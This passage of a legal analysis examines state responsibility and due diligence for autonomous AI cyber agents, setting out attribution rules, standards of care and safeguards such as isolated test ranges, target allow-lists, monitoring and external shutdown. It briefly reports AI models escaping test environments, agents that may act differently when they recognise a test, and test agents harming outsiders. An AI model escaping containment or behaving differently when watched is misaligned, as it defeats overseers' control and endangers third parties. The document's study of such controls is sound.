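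If courts accept that approach, a claim about mistaken self-defence will closely resemble a claim about due diligence, because both would depend on decisions people made before the harm. A reasonable state would have to consider that an enemy might corrupt the drone's training data, or that two countries' drones might provoke each other. A state would also have trouble pleading *force majeure*, which covers irresistible or unforeseen events beyond its control. It cannot use this defence if it helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it.

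### What due diligence adds

Some harmful operations do not clearly break any of these prohibitions. Suppose a software agent escapes from a government laboratory during a test and crashes a foreign clinic's booking system for three days. Nobody intended to coerce the foreign government, the crash does not amount to force, and states disagree about whether a temporary failure violates sovereignty. The foreign government could still invoke the no-harm rule, if that rule covers harm to data and computer functions.

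Kreuzer argues that the harm prevention rule, his name for the combined duty, includes a negative duty not to cause significant harm as well as a positive duty to take care to prevent others from causing it. He reasons that it would be odd if a state had to guard against harm by others but were free to cause the same harm itself. He finds support in New Zealand's 2020 position that territorial sovereignty prohibits states from using cyber means to cause significant harmful effects in another state. He also rejects the idea, which he sees behind some British and American statements, that states may do anything that no specific rule forbids.

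Kreuzer applies the standard of due diligence to a state's positive duty to prevent harm. It is less clear whether a state accused of breaching its negative duty not to cause harm can also defend itself by showing that it took care. His examples are mainly deliberate operations, such as tampering with the internet's main protocols, and taking care does not excuse deliberate sabotage. For an accident such as the escape from the laboratory, it makes more sense to ask whether the government took reasonable care. Otherwise the state would be strictly liable for every significant accident in its own laboratories, which few governments have accepted.

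The ICJ has applied this kind of duty to a state's own project. In 2015 it held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road that the government was building along its river border with Nicaragua. Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm, but the failure to assess the risk was itself a breach. The case shows that a duty of prevention can bind a state as an operator, not only as a regulator of private companies. However, it concerned environmental law, so it does not prove that governments must assess their AI agents.

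Location matters less when the state runs the system itself. According to Kreuzer, the Tallinn experts thought that a state also owes the duty abroad if it has exclusive control over the computers or activities there. If two states run a facility together, both owe the duty. A government therefore could not avoid the duty by running its agents on servers in another country.

Boutin also argues that a state can be responsible before anyone suffers harm, because developing or buying a system is state conduct. If a duty applies at that stage, the state breaches it by failing to take the required steps. For military AI, Boutin relies on duties under the law of armed conflict and human rights law. For example, states that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Boutin would extend this review to other AI tools that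 the military uses to conduct hostilities.

A government that buys a system must also test it and ask the supplier the right questions. According to Boutin, neither trade secrets nor technical complexity excuses wilful blindness. If tests show that the system can't comply with the law, the state should stop the project or redesign it to give people a larger role.

This argument is strongest where a treaty or an established rule imposes a duty on developers. Outside armed conflict, the injured state would probably have to rely on the no-harm rule, and few states have clearly accepted that rule for non-physical cyber harm. Poor testing may be good evidence of carelessness after an accident, but a foreign government would find it much harder to base a claim on poor testing alone.

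### Private companies under American control

In August 2026 the United States announced a programme that combines these categories. The presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026) allows vetted American companies to secretly enter the computers of foreign criminal groups to gather information, and also to disrupt or destroy those computers. Two directors, from the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing. The company acts only on the government's behalf and under its supervision.

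The memorandum stresses this control partly because breaking into computers without authorisation is a crime in the United States. The same control also makes the companies' operations acts of the United States under international law. Article 8 plainly applies to a company that follows the directors' written instructions. Article 5 may apply too, because the companies do work for law enforcement, though one could argue that a memorandum and a contract are not enough to empower them by law.

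Suppose the directors approve an attack on a ransomware gang's server, and the company's agent follows the gang's files to a hospital computer in a third country and disables that too. Under Article 5, it would not matter that the company had exceeded its authority. Under Article 8, the United States would be responsible if the intrusion was incidental to the mission, which it probably was. If an employee instead used the access to steal a competitor's designs, the theft would be a private act, and the injured state would have to show that the United States had failed in its duty of care, perhaps by vetting or supervising the company badly.

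Nothing in the memorandum excludes AI agents, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, an analysis from the same month. If an agent carried out the operation, the written approval would contain less detail, because the directors would be approving a target and a set of limits without knowing each step. If Crawford was right about open-ended instructions, that lack of knowledge would not help the United States avoid responsibility.

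The directors may not approve operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack. These limits do not rule out operations that violate sovereignty. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes the programme as a tool for federal law enforcement against groups in foreign jurisdictions. Schmitt considered almost exactly this case in 2020. He argued that if a state sends an autonomous program into criminals' computers abroad without the local government's consent, it violates sovereignty and usurps that government's exclusive right to enforce the law there.

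The White House memorandum requires the programme to respect the United States' international obligations, so what the programme may do depends largely on how government lawyers interpret them. The government could seek the host state's consent or deny that such operations violate sovereignty. It would have more difficulty calling an operation a countermeasure, because countermeasures respond to a *state's* wrongful act, and the memorandum presumes that a criminal group is not part of a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

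Schmitt identifies a way round this problem. If the host state breached its duty of due diligence by letting the gang operate, the injured state may be able to take countermeasures for that breach. But the United States has not accepted a general duty of due diligence. Accepting one would give it a better legal case for some of these operations.

What an injured state has to prove depends on who ran the system:

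| Operator | Applicable rule | What the injured state must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Army unit or other state organ | Article 4, and Article 7 if officials exceeded their authority | The organ used the system in an official capacity, and the operation broke a rule such as sovereignty |
| Contractor with governmental authority | Articles 5 and 7 | The law gave the contractor this authority, it acted in that capacity, and the operation broke a rule |
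| Company acting for the state | Article 8 | The state instructed, directed or effectively controlled the operation, the harmful act was part of it or incidental to it, and it broke a rule |
| Independent company whose operation the state adopts | Article 11 | The state clearly adopted the operation as its own, and the operation broke a rule |
| Any other independent company | Corfu Channel rule or no-harm rule | The state knew or should have known of an act contrary to the injured state's rights, or there was a risk of significant harm, and the state failed to take reasonable care |
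| State organ whose accident broke no direct prohibition | No-harm rule | The organ's activity created a risk of significant harm, and the state failed to take reasonable care |

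## How much care is required?

A state that knows or should know of a danger must take reasonable care. In the *Alabama* arbitration, Britain proposed that this meant "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States wanted care that matched the importance of the matter and the power of the state. The arbitrators seem to have preferred the American standard, according to the commentary on the 2001 Articles on Prevention in the International Law Commission's *International liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited by international law*. Under the British standard, a government that failed to protect its own hospitals from hackers would have had little duty to protect hospitals abroad any better.

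Besson describes the modern standard as having two steps. A court first asks what any reasonable government would have done, then adjusts the answer to the particular state and its circumstances. The first step sets a minimum for every state. The ILC had in mind the care expected of "a good Government", which has a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor dangerous activities. For computer networks, that minimum probably means at least a law against hacking, police who can enforce it and an office that reads incoming warnings.

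### Six parameters

For the second step, Besson lists six parameters that raise or lower the standard, one of which is how much the state knows. If a ministry has read that a certain kind of malware is spreading worldwide, warning local companies may be enough. But if the state's police have the address of a server that will attack a foreign power company tonight, they should try to disconnect it.

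Capacity covers money, staff, technical skill and logistics. A state whose experts can isolate a server within an hour should normally do so, but one with three specialists, all busy responding to an attack on the national tax office, may reasonably take longer or ask a neighbour for help.

The care required also depends on how much control the state has over the source of the danger. A government can do much more about a server in its capital than about one that a citizen rents abroad, and Besson notes that the law requires less care where control is extraterritorial. Control is greatest when the government runs the system itself, because it can switch off its own AI agent without a warrant and could have chosen not to start it.

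More care is required when harm is more likely, even if the harm would be no worse. Suppose a laboratory tests a self-spreading program on an isolated network, then repeats the test on computers connected to the internet. An escape would do the same damage in either case, but the second test requires more care because an escape is much more likely.

The care required should also increase with the severity of the possible harm. Two agents may be equally likely to leave their test network, but one can only read web pages while the other has tools for wiping disks. Human rights courts expect more of a state when a more fundamental right is at stake, such as the right to life. By analogy, a government should take more care over a program that could reach hospitals than over one that could reach online shops.

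The last parameter is the vulnerability of the people exposed. Courts have used it mainly in human rights cases, for example to protect children. Diplomats also receive extra protection because of their special position. A cyber equivalent would be patients who depend on networked ventilators. This parameter is the hardest to apply to computers, because a government often can't tell who is using a machine abroad. But if an agency's scanning program reports finding medical devices, the agency should stop and reconsider.

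### Influence without control

In the Bosnian genocide case, the ICJ had to decide how much a state must do about people it does not control. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The Court held in 2007 that the killings were not Serbia's own acts, but that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent them. It looked at Serbia's capacity to influence the killers, which depended on factors such as distance and "political links, as well as links of all other kinds". Serbia had significant influence over the Bosnian Serb authorities and should have used that influence to try to prevent the killings.

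The Court found Serbia in breach even if Serbian efforts to prevent the genocide might have failed. It refused compensation because it could not be sufficiently certain that such efforts would have succeeded.

This test could cover a government that pays or shelters a hacking group without directing its operations. Even if the group's attacks are not attributable to the state, the government could tell the group to stop and threaten to withdraw its support. The test would also cover hackers working from servers in another country. That goes well beyond the *Corfu Channel* rule, which concerns a state's own territory. The Court was also interpreting a treaty on genocide, so it would be rash to assume that customary law requires a government to use all its influence abroad against every serious hack.

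The level of effort that the International Court of Justice requires is easier to apply to cyber harm. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court repeated its 2007 statement that states must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent harm so far as possible. A state may use only means that international law allows, so it need not break into a foreign server to stop its own citizens. Gaps in its domestic law are a weaker excuse, and the tribunal in the *Alabama* case rejected that defence when Britain raised it.

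### Article 3 of the 2001 Articles

Article 3 requires the state of origin to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm or "at any event to minimize the risk thereof". The ILC chose the words "at any event" to give prevention priority. A government should therefore look for ways to prevent harm before it considers how much risk it can tolerate. For example, it should keep a self-spreading program off the internet altogether, if it can, before planning how to limit an escape.

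The required care is proportional to the hazard, and "ultrahazardous" activities need much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement. Most software would not fall into that category, but a program that could spread by itself and shut down power grids would be a good candidate.

The state must also enforce its policies, and the ILC treated accepted international standards as a necessary reference point for judging them. Preventing harm efficiently may require better technology, more money and trained staff. A state does not generally bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but it has a continuing duty to find out which activities are dangerous. The standard of reasonable care can change, so a test network that was good enough two years ago may be inadequate for a more capable agent.

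The ILC thought that a state might have to act even without full scientific certainty if the damage could be serious or irreversible. A laboratory could not defend an unprotected test just by saying that nobody had proved the program would escape.

### "Stringent" care in the climate opinions

Two international courts have recently described a very demanding version of the standard. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (2024) advised that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to take "stringent" care to prevent greenhouse gases from polluting the sea, because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high. It added that the standard can be "even more stringent" for pollution that affects other states.

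In July 2025 the ICJ used the same word for the customary duty to protect the climate system. It reasoned that science had established the risk beyond dispute, and that the danger was urgent and affected every state. Under both opinions the duty remains one of conduct, but a state cannot decide for itself how much effort is necessary, because both courts called for an objective assessment.

The courts' method carries over to software quite well because it doesn't depend on the chemistry of greenhouse gases. The ICJ held that care must increase with the probability and seriousness of harm, and that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess it. States should use readily available technology that can deal with a risk, although the cost may be crucial for a state with limited means. In *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, Foster says the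 ICJ's opinion strengthens due diligence as a standard that courts read widely into international law.

Applying the word "stringent" to autonomous cyber systems is harder to justify. On climate change, the courts could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and on treaties with a temperature goal. Governments have no comparable agreed figures for how often AI agents leave their test networks. Greenhouse gases also accumulate regardless of who emits them, whereas most software never harms anyone abroad. When software does cause harm, victims can sometimes restore their data from a backup.

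The case for responsibility is in one respect easier with software than with emissions, because investigators can sometimes trace a worm to a single release. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea acknowledged how difficult it would be to show that one state's emissions had damaged another state.

A court should require stringent care for a particular software activity when there is good evidence that it could cause grave and lasting harm, not just because it involves AI. The case for stringent care is much stronger for an agent that runs unattended with destructive tools and a live internet connection than for one that sorts a ministry's email.

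Some participants asked the tribunal to impose an obligation of result on governmental activities and limit due diligence to private ones. The tribunal instead treated the whole obligation as one of conduct. If a state's own system causes harm through a laboratory accident, this gives some support to a defence that the state took care, though the tribunal was interpreting a treaty about the sea.

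### Preventing harm or only stopping it

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must take precautions before it knows of any particular cyber operation. The *Tallinn Manual* rejects a general duty of prevention. Under the manual, a state must act against operations it knows about, but it need not secure all the networks on its territory in case someone misuses them. This position fits the word "knowingly" in *Corfu Channel* and does not require governments to protect millions of private machines against unknown attackers.

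The no-harm cases support a wider duty, one that applies before harm occurs. The ICJ's climate opinion applies the duty of prevention where "no harm has yet been caused" but there is a risk of significant harm. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court required vigilance in enforcing rules and monitoring operators, which a government needs to start before an accident.

The ILC also cites the 1986 pollution of the Rhine from a Sandoz chemical site in Switzerland. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to take due care to prevent the accident because it had not regulated the industry adequately. This failure did not depend on any official knowing that the accident was about to happen.

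Each side is largely right about a different rule. The *Corfu Channel* rule mainly concerns stopping a known operation, while the no-harm rule concerns reducing risk beforehand. Even the *Corfu Channel* rule probably requires some preparation, though far less than securing every network in the country, since a government with no power to disconnect a server could hardly comply with it.

The dispute matters most for autonomous systems, which may do all their damage before anyone can report it. That risk is a strong reason for states to accept a duty of prevention in cyberspace, but it doesn't prove that they have accepted one.

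The Tallinn experts' position is least persuasive for systems that a government runs itself, because the government can take precautions with those systems without monitoring anyone else's network.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government agency plans 500 cyber operations in a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading beyond its target. If the operations are independent, the chance that all of them stay contained is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. The chance that at least one spreads is about 39%.

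The risk is 0.1% for an official approving one operation, but 39% for a minister approving the year's programme. The ICJ's reasoning on climate change supports assessing the programme as a whole. The court required states to assess the cumulative effects of their acts and planned activities, because acts that seem insignificant alone can cause significant harm together.

Suppose a safeguard costs $5,000 per operation, or $2.5 million for the year, and cuts the chance of escape to 1 in 20,000. The expected harm in the table is the average number of escapes multiplied by the cost of one escape.

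| Invented figures for 500 operations | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one escape | About 39% | About 2.5% |
| Average number of escapes | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Expected harm if an escape costs $40 million | $20 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm if an escape costs $200,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |

If an escape would cost $40 million, a $2.5 million safeguard avoids $19 million in expected harm, and the agency would have trouble explaining why it left the safeguard out. If an escape would cost only $200,000, the same safeguard avoids $95,000 in expected harm, and leaving it out looks much more reasonable.

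The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar comparison for negligence cases in 1947. International law has no such formula, but Article 10 of the 2001 Articles lists factors for states to consider when they consult each other, including the degree of risk, the importance of the activity and the cost of prevention. The ILC thought these factors would help states compare costs and benefits, but deliberately did not rank or weight them.

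Besson warns against reducing reasonableness to an economic calculation. Due diligence rests on the equality of states, so a court should ask what one state can fairly expect of another, especially when one country benefits from an operation and another bears the risk. A $60 million safeguard would fail the comparison even against a $40 million escape, but the foreign victims could still ask why the agency did not run fewer operations or do the work another way. Article 10 mentions alternative activities. The table also leaves out deaths, which would be the most important part of the harm if an escape could kill patients.

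The probabilities are also less certain than they look in the table. If all 500 operations use the same agent on the same badly configured network, they may fail together. The average number of escapes would still be 0.5, but the chance of at least one would be lower, and several might happen at once. The agency also may not know that the rate is 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that it is no higher, the agency would need about 3,000 similar, independent operations in a row without an escape.

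### What poorer states must do

A state's wealth affects how much care it must take, but even the poorest states owe some. The ILC expected less of states with fewer resources and less developed institutions, but still required vigilance and some monitoring of hazardous activities. The ICJ accepted that a state may not be at fault if it lacks the capacity to obtain or act on scientific information. It also held that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption, and that the standard rises as a state's capacity grows.

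Suppose a government with three cyber specialists receives a detailed warning that a local server is attacking foreign clinics. It may be unable to analyse the malware, but it can telephone the hosting company and ask another state for technical help. If it does both and the attack still continues for two days, it has probably taken reasonable care. The same delay would be harder to justify for a rich state with a round-the-clock response team.

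A lower standard may attract criminals to the countries that can do least about them. Holding those countries to a standard they cannot meet would not stop the criminals either. Oyarzábal wants the ILC to examine how international cooperation can help states meet duties beyond their own capacities, which seems more useful than either approach.

Limited capacity is a weaker excuse when the state itself creates the danger. A poor government cannot easily inspect every data centre, but it can decide not to run a hacking agent it cannot supervise.

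Poorer states may also suspect that richer ones will define "reasonable" to suit themselves. Besson concedes that the notion is mainly Western. In older disputes over foreign investors, European governments demanded an international minimum standard, while Latin American governments insisted that foreigners be treated the same as nationals. If a few advanced cyber powers set the standard for everyone, similar disputes could easily arise.

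### Does a flexible standard guide anyone?

According to Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025), the courts have made due diligence objective and given states a comprehensive set of factors, which answers the possible objection that a government can't comply with a standard whose content it learns only after the harm. There are now more than a dozen factors, including those added by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

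A longer list of factors makes it harder for a government to overlook something, but doesn't tell it what to do when the factors conflict. Climate law is more definite largely because treaties and scientific reports provide targets, and governments have nothing similar for autonomous cyber systems.

More detailed technical standards would help clarify how much care is required. The ICJ held that non-binding norms can inform the required care, so a court could take into account a voluntary standard for testing agents. Besson warns that relying too heavily on such standards may lead courts to check whether a state followed a procedure instead of whether it acted reasonably. For example, a state agency could complete every required form and still connect a dangerous agent to the internet.

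Oyarzábal wants the ILC to give states clear guidance without binding them to an overly rigid framework. The existing standard is already clear in extreme cases. For example, a government fails to take reasonable care if it ignores a precise warning about an attack on a hospital, but missing an entirely new kind of attack that lasts four seconds is probably consistent with reasonable care.

It gives much less help with cases in between. Besson replies that judges can reach a definite conclusion in each case by reasoning from its facts, but this works best where courts hear many cases, and no court has yet heard one on cyber due diligence. Until one does, a government can at least record before each operation which risks it considered and why it thought its precautions were enough. Besson thinks reasonable care includes being able to give such reasons, and reasons recorded beforehand are more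 credible than those produced after an accident.

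## What safeguards must a state build into its own autonomous cyber systems?

No treaty lists the safeguards that a state must build into its own autonomous cyber systems. Lawyers have to derive them from the general duty to prevent harm, from the law of armed conflict and from proposals by scholars and policy researchers. In the order a government would take them, the main ones are:

| Safeguard | Basis in peacetime | Basis in armed conflict |
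|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Customary law for environmental harm, disputed for other harm | Duty of constant care to spare civilians |
| Legal review | No specific rule | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, for its parties |
| Testing in an isolated network | Proposals | No separate rule, but a review needs the results |
| Limits on targets and reach | Proposals | Duty to take all feasible precautions in attack |
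| Approval by a named official | The 2001 Articles on Prevention call for state approval; naming an official is policy | Duties fall on those who plan or decide on an attack |
| Live monitoring | The 2001 Articles call for monitoring, though not live monitoring | Duty of constant care |
| A tested means of stopping the system | Proposals | Duty to cancel or suspend certain attacks |
| Records that nobody can alter | Proposals | No specific rule |

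If a cheap and well-known safeguard would have prevented the harm, its absence is evidence that the state did not take reasonable care, even if no rule specifically required that safeguard.

### Assessing the risk first

Under Article 7 of the 2001 Articles, a state must base its decision to authorise a hazardous activity on an assessment of the cross-border harm it could cause. The International Law Commission left most of the assessment's contents to national law, but expected it to connect the risk with the harm that might follow. Operators normally write the assessment. The Commission presumed that the state would then designate an authority to evaluate it and would accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. This evaluation is especially useful when the operator is a government agency, because the team that wants to run an AI agent should not be the only judge of its dangers.

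The ILC quoted a convention on environmental assessment as a model. The convention requires a description of the activity, its likely effects, ways to reduce them, reasonable alternatives (including doing nothing), and gaps in knowledge. An agency planning to test a hacking agent could cover the same points. It would list the agent's tools and network access, consider whether a simulated target would be enough, and state what nobody yet knows about the agent's behaviour.

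The ICJ has made impact assessment a duty under customary law, at least for the environment. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), it said that an impact assessment "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" where an industrial project risks significant cross-border harm. The assessment must come before the project goes ahead, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of the case. The Court also found that Uruguay had failed to cooperate properly with Argentina while planning two mills, but had not breached its duties to protect the river by authorising one of them. A state can therefore breach a procedural duty without breaching the duty to prevent harm.

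Five years later, the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* decided two linked cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua and set out the duty in three steps. A state must first find out whether an activity carries a risk of significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the other state in good faith, where this is needed to decide on precautions.

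Nicaragua's plan to dredge a border river carried no significant risk to Costa Rica, so Nicaragua did not have to go beyond the first step and carry out a full assessment or give notice. Costa Rica's road along the same river did carry a significant risk, so Costa Rica committed a breach by failing to assess it, even without proof of significant harm. According to the Court's press release, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the road added at most 2 percent to the river's sediment load.

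A cyber agency might be tempted to use two defences that failed for Costa Rica. Costa Rica pointed to its environmental studies, but these examined stretches of road it had already built. It also relied on a state of emergency declared about two months after construction began, but the Court held that it had not shown an emergency that could justify skipping the assessment. By the same reasoning, a report written after an agent has escaped would not make up for a missing assessment, and an agency that pleads urgency would have to prove it.

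The Court declared that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully but rejected Nicaragua's other requests. A state that skips an assessment but causes no harm may therefore face little more than such a declaration.

Coco and Dias write that a state breaches the no-harm rule only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. This is hard to reconcile with the finding against Costa Rica unless assessment is a separate duty, and they do list it among the rules that require a specific result. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, says the Court has been ambiguous about how such procedural duties relate to due diligence.

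### Does the assessment duty reach software?

In the 2015 judgment, the ICJ wrote that the principle behind the duty applies generally to proposed activities that may have a significant cross-border impact, not only to industrial ones. Read alone, that sentence would cover a government's test of a hacking agent, but the Court's next sentence concerns "environmental harm", and nobody in the case had argued about anything else.

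Article 7 of the 2001 Articles is wider, because the International Law Commission wanted assessments to cover people and property as well as the environment, though only for harm through physical consequences. A program that could shut down a foreign power station fits that description fairly well, but one that could only delete files does not. A duty to assess the latter therefore depends on the disputed claim that the no-harm rule covers harm to data.

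The first of the Court's three steps, asking whether a system could cause serious harm abroad, should in practice apply to both programs. This takes an agency a few days at most, and a government that never asked would struggle to argue later that it had taken reasonable care.

Notification is harder to apply to software. Under Article 8, the state of origin must notify the states likely to suffer harm and wait up to six months for their response before it authorises the activity. Those states have no veto. A factory's neighbours are easy to identify, but a self-spreading program might reach any country, so the state may not know whom to notify. Governments also will not notify the target of a secret operation. The procedure suits a planned laboratory test better, particularly one that will use servers in a known foreign country.

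For AI in general, Coco and Dias propose assessing a system throughout its life. The assessment would cover the system's instructions, training data, accuracy and behaviour in unexpected situations. They also recommend outside audits, research into AI's harms and training for operators. They offer these measures as a guide to what due diligence may require, not as a list of existing rules.

If developers cannot explain how a machine-learning system reaches its decisions, a state can limit what the system does, for example by allowing it to find flaws in software but not to exploit them. This is more realistic than avoiding such systems and perhaps returning to simpler programs, as Coco and Dias recommend. Their recommendation now looks too strict because it would rule out practically every current AI agent.

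### Legal review under Article 36

A system can be unlawful even when it works as intended. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies even in peacetime. Lawyers disagree about whether it also binds states outside the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks all states must carry out a similar review as part of their duty to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict.

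The treaty does not prescribe a procedure. In the book edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland propose a nine-step procedure for autonomous cyber capabilities. Reviewers start with the technical facts, including how predictable the software is, what safeguards it contains and how people interact with it. They then identify its normal or expected use and decide whether it counts as a weapon. After that, they check it against the specific and general rules on weapons, other international law and domestic law, and give their advice.

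Article 36 leaves out many systems that could cause an accident. A program that wrecks an enemy's air-defence computers may be a weapon, but one that only maps a network or copies files probably is not. A research institute testing a commercial agent would not normally consider it a weapon either. Reviewers also concentrate on normal use and do not have to foresee every misuse, whereas an agent that leaves its test network is doing something its operators did not expect.

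The greatest difficulty is software that changes after approval, because a review describes the system only as it was on a particular day. Under ICRC guidance, a state should review a weapon again if a modification alters its function. That is manageable for a missile that gets a new warhead every ten years, but an agency may give an AI agent a new model, instructions or tools every month.

Coco and Dias recommend periodic reviews for weapons that learn, but if someone makes a dangerous change the day after a review, it could go unchecked until the next one. Article 6 of the 2001 Articles suggests a better trigger, since it requires fresh authorisation for any "major change" that may increase a risk or alter its nature or scope. One of the International Law Commission's examples is the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. Replacing an agent's underlying model would qualify,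 as would giving it internet access or a tool that can erase disks, but correcting a spelling mistake in its menu would not.

Some programs may change without anyone deciding to change them. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop where military and academic experts discussed malware that uses generative AI to rewrite its own code. They thought the malware's results could be hard to foresee. Lawyers cannot review a version that does not exist yet, so the government can either prevent the program from changing itself after approval or set outer limits, such as a list of permitted targets, that the program cannot alter.

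### Testing in an isolated network

Reviewers need evidence of how the system behaves, and the safest place to collect it is a cyber range, a simulated network where the system can attack machines without harming anyone.

Testing is the first of eight guardrails for AI agents that Just Security published in August 2026. The proposal calls for test ranges that are realistic, representative and highly secure. It concerns agents in the American programme of private operations, but most of it would also suit agents that a government runs itself.

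A test range with a live internet connection resembles the real world more closely, but it gives the agent a way out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws, despite OpenAI's containment measures. An instruction to stay inside is therefore not enough, and neither is a software barrier that nobody has tried to break. For a highly capable agent, the range should have no physical connection to outside networks. If the agent needs web pages, staff can load copies onto the range beforehand. A separate team should also try to break out of the range before the agent is tested there.

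Good results on a secure range can still be misleading, because the simulated companies may be simpler than real ones and an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. According to the Lieber Institute, available testing methods often cannot make commanders much more certain that an AI system is reliable. Good results therefore justify moving only to a slightly less restricted test.

### Limits on targets and reach

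A state can limit both what a system attacks and how far it spreads. The Stuxnet worm had good limits on what it attacked. It interfered only with equipment run by particular Siemens software, and it had an expiry date of 24 June 2012. Yet it copied itself onto many computers unconnected to Iran's nuclear programme. It did little damage there, but a mistake in the code that recognised its target could have caused much wider harm.

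In armed conflict, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and take all feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a commander who could easily have given the system an expiry date would need a reason for not doing so. Article 58 adds a duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, for instance by separating military networks from civilian ones as far as possible. Separation also makes it harder for an attacker's program to spread from military networks to civilian ones, such as a hospital's.

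Outside armed conflict, such limits are mostly proposals. Coco and Dias suggest that systems deactivate themselves after a set time or when a critical safety feature degrades. A Just Security article proposes allowing AI operations only against targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk, including the risk that the agent goes wrong.

The most important design choice is how the system treats machines the operator hasn't listed. An operator can list the forbidden machines and permit the rest, or list the permitted machines and forbid the rest. The first method fails whenever the operator forgets something, and nobody can list every clinic in the world. The legal scholar Dustin Lewis, whose checklist Coco and Dias adopt, warns of a similar error he calls "normative inversion", in which a system reverses a legal presumption. For example, the law presumes in case of doubt that a person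 is a civilian, but an inverted system would treat everyone as a target until it found proof of civilian status.

Even a short list of permitted machines can include ones that innocent people use. A hosting company may reassign a criminal's IP address to a dentist the following week, or a single server may hold the files of a gang and of fifty innocent businesses. The operator has to check the list shortly before the operation, and equipment outside the agent's control should enforce it.

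### Who approves the operation

Article 6 of the 2001 Articles requires a state to authorise a hazardous activity before it starts. The state must also authorise activities that were already under way when it accepted the rule. If the operator breaks the conditions of the authorisation, the state must respond, where necessary by ending the authorisation. The ILC left the form of approval to each state, so international law does not require a particular person to sign.

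Naming an official is still sensible. If six offices each approve part of an operation, each may assume that another has checked whether the agent can reach the internet. A single official who must sign for the whole operation has a reason to ask. The American memorandum of August 2026 goes a little further by requiring two written approvals.

For AI agents, a Just Security article proposes splitting the decision differently. Senior officials would certify that the system is technically fit, and political leaders would decide whether using it is appropriate. Congressional committees would receive the decision and the reasons for it, even if the decision was not to use the system. Reporting refusals is useful because it would show the committees whether officials ever say no.

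Approval is a poor safeguard when officials sign out of habit or do not understand the system. An official who signs dozens of forms in an afternoon has probably not read them. Participants in the Lieber Institute's workshop feared that a commander acting in good faith might be unable to judge whether relying on an AI tool was reasonable. A partial remedy is a short form that states which version of the system the official is approving, which machines it may be used against, what tools it may use and when the approval expires. Anything outside those terms would need a new signature.

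### Watching the system and stopping it

Article 5 of the 2001 Articles calls for "suitable monitoring mechanisms", by which the ILC mainly meant inspections. An annual inspection may be enough for a chemical plant, but an AI agent can start and finish an attack within hours. Just Security therefore proposes real-time monitoring during testing and use, and built-in ways for operators to intervene, restrict the system or shut it down.

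Human oversight is too slow to be the only safeguard. If an agent takes 20 actions a second and an alert operator needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and react, the agent will take 600 more actions in that time. Automatic controls must therefore block the most dangerous steps, such as contact with a machine that is not on the approved list, while people handle patterns and doubtful cases.

People also tend to accept a computer's output without questioning it, which Coco and Dias describe as "automation bias". They add that officials may use a machine's decision as a "moral buffer" for something they would be uncomfortable doing themselves. Coco and Dias judge human oversight by whether the person actually reduces the risk. An untrained night-shift worker who has nine screens to watch and no authority to stop anything would not reduce it. Monitoring failed at a British government institute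 in 2026, when its test agents acted against people outside the test.

How much supervision is reasonable depends on the system and its surroundings. A simple program attacking one verified military computer on a closed network might need little supervision once it has started, if it stops automatically in case of doubt. An AI agent that responds to incoming attacks over the internet needs a great deal of supervision, because nobody can check its targets in advance.

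The Lieber Institute's experts noted that in a fast-moving battle it may sometimes be reasonable to rely on an AI's output without checking it. That argument is much weaker in peacetime, when the government itself has usually chosen how fast to act.

The duty to stop an attack is clearest in armed conflict. Article 57 requires those in charge to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and they cannot do this with a weapon that no longer responds. When states negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, some delegates wanted especially dangerous weapons to have devices that would make them harmless once the user lost control of them.

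Operators should be able to stop an agent from outside by cutting its network connection and cancelling its passwords, because the fault that makes it misbehave may also disable a stop button inside its own software. It is safer still if the agent halts unless it receives fresh permission every few minutes. A worm that has spread beyond its makers' reach cannot receive an order to stop, so it needs a built-in expiry date.

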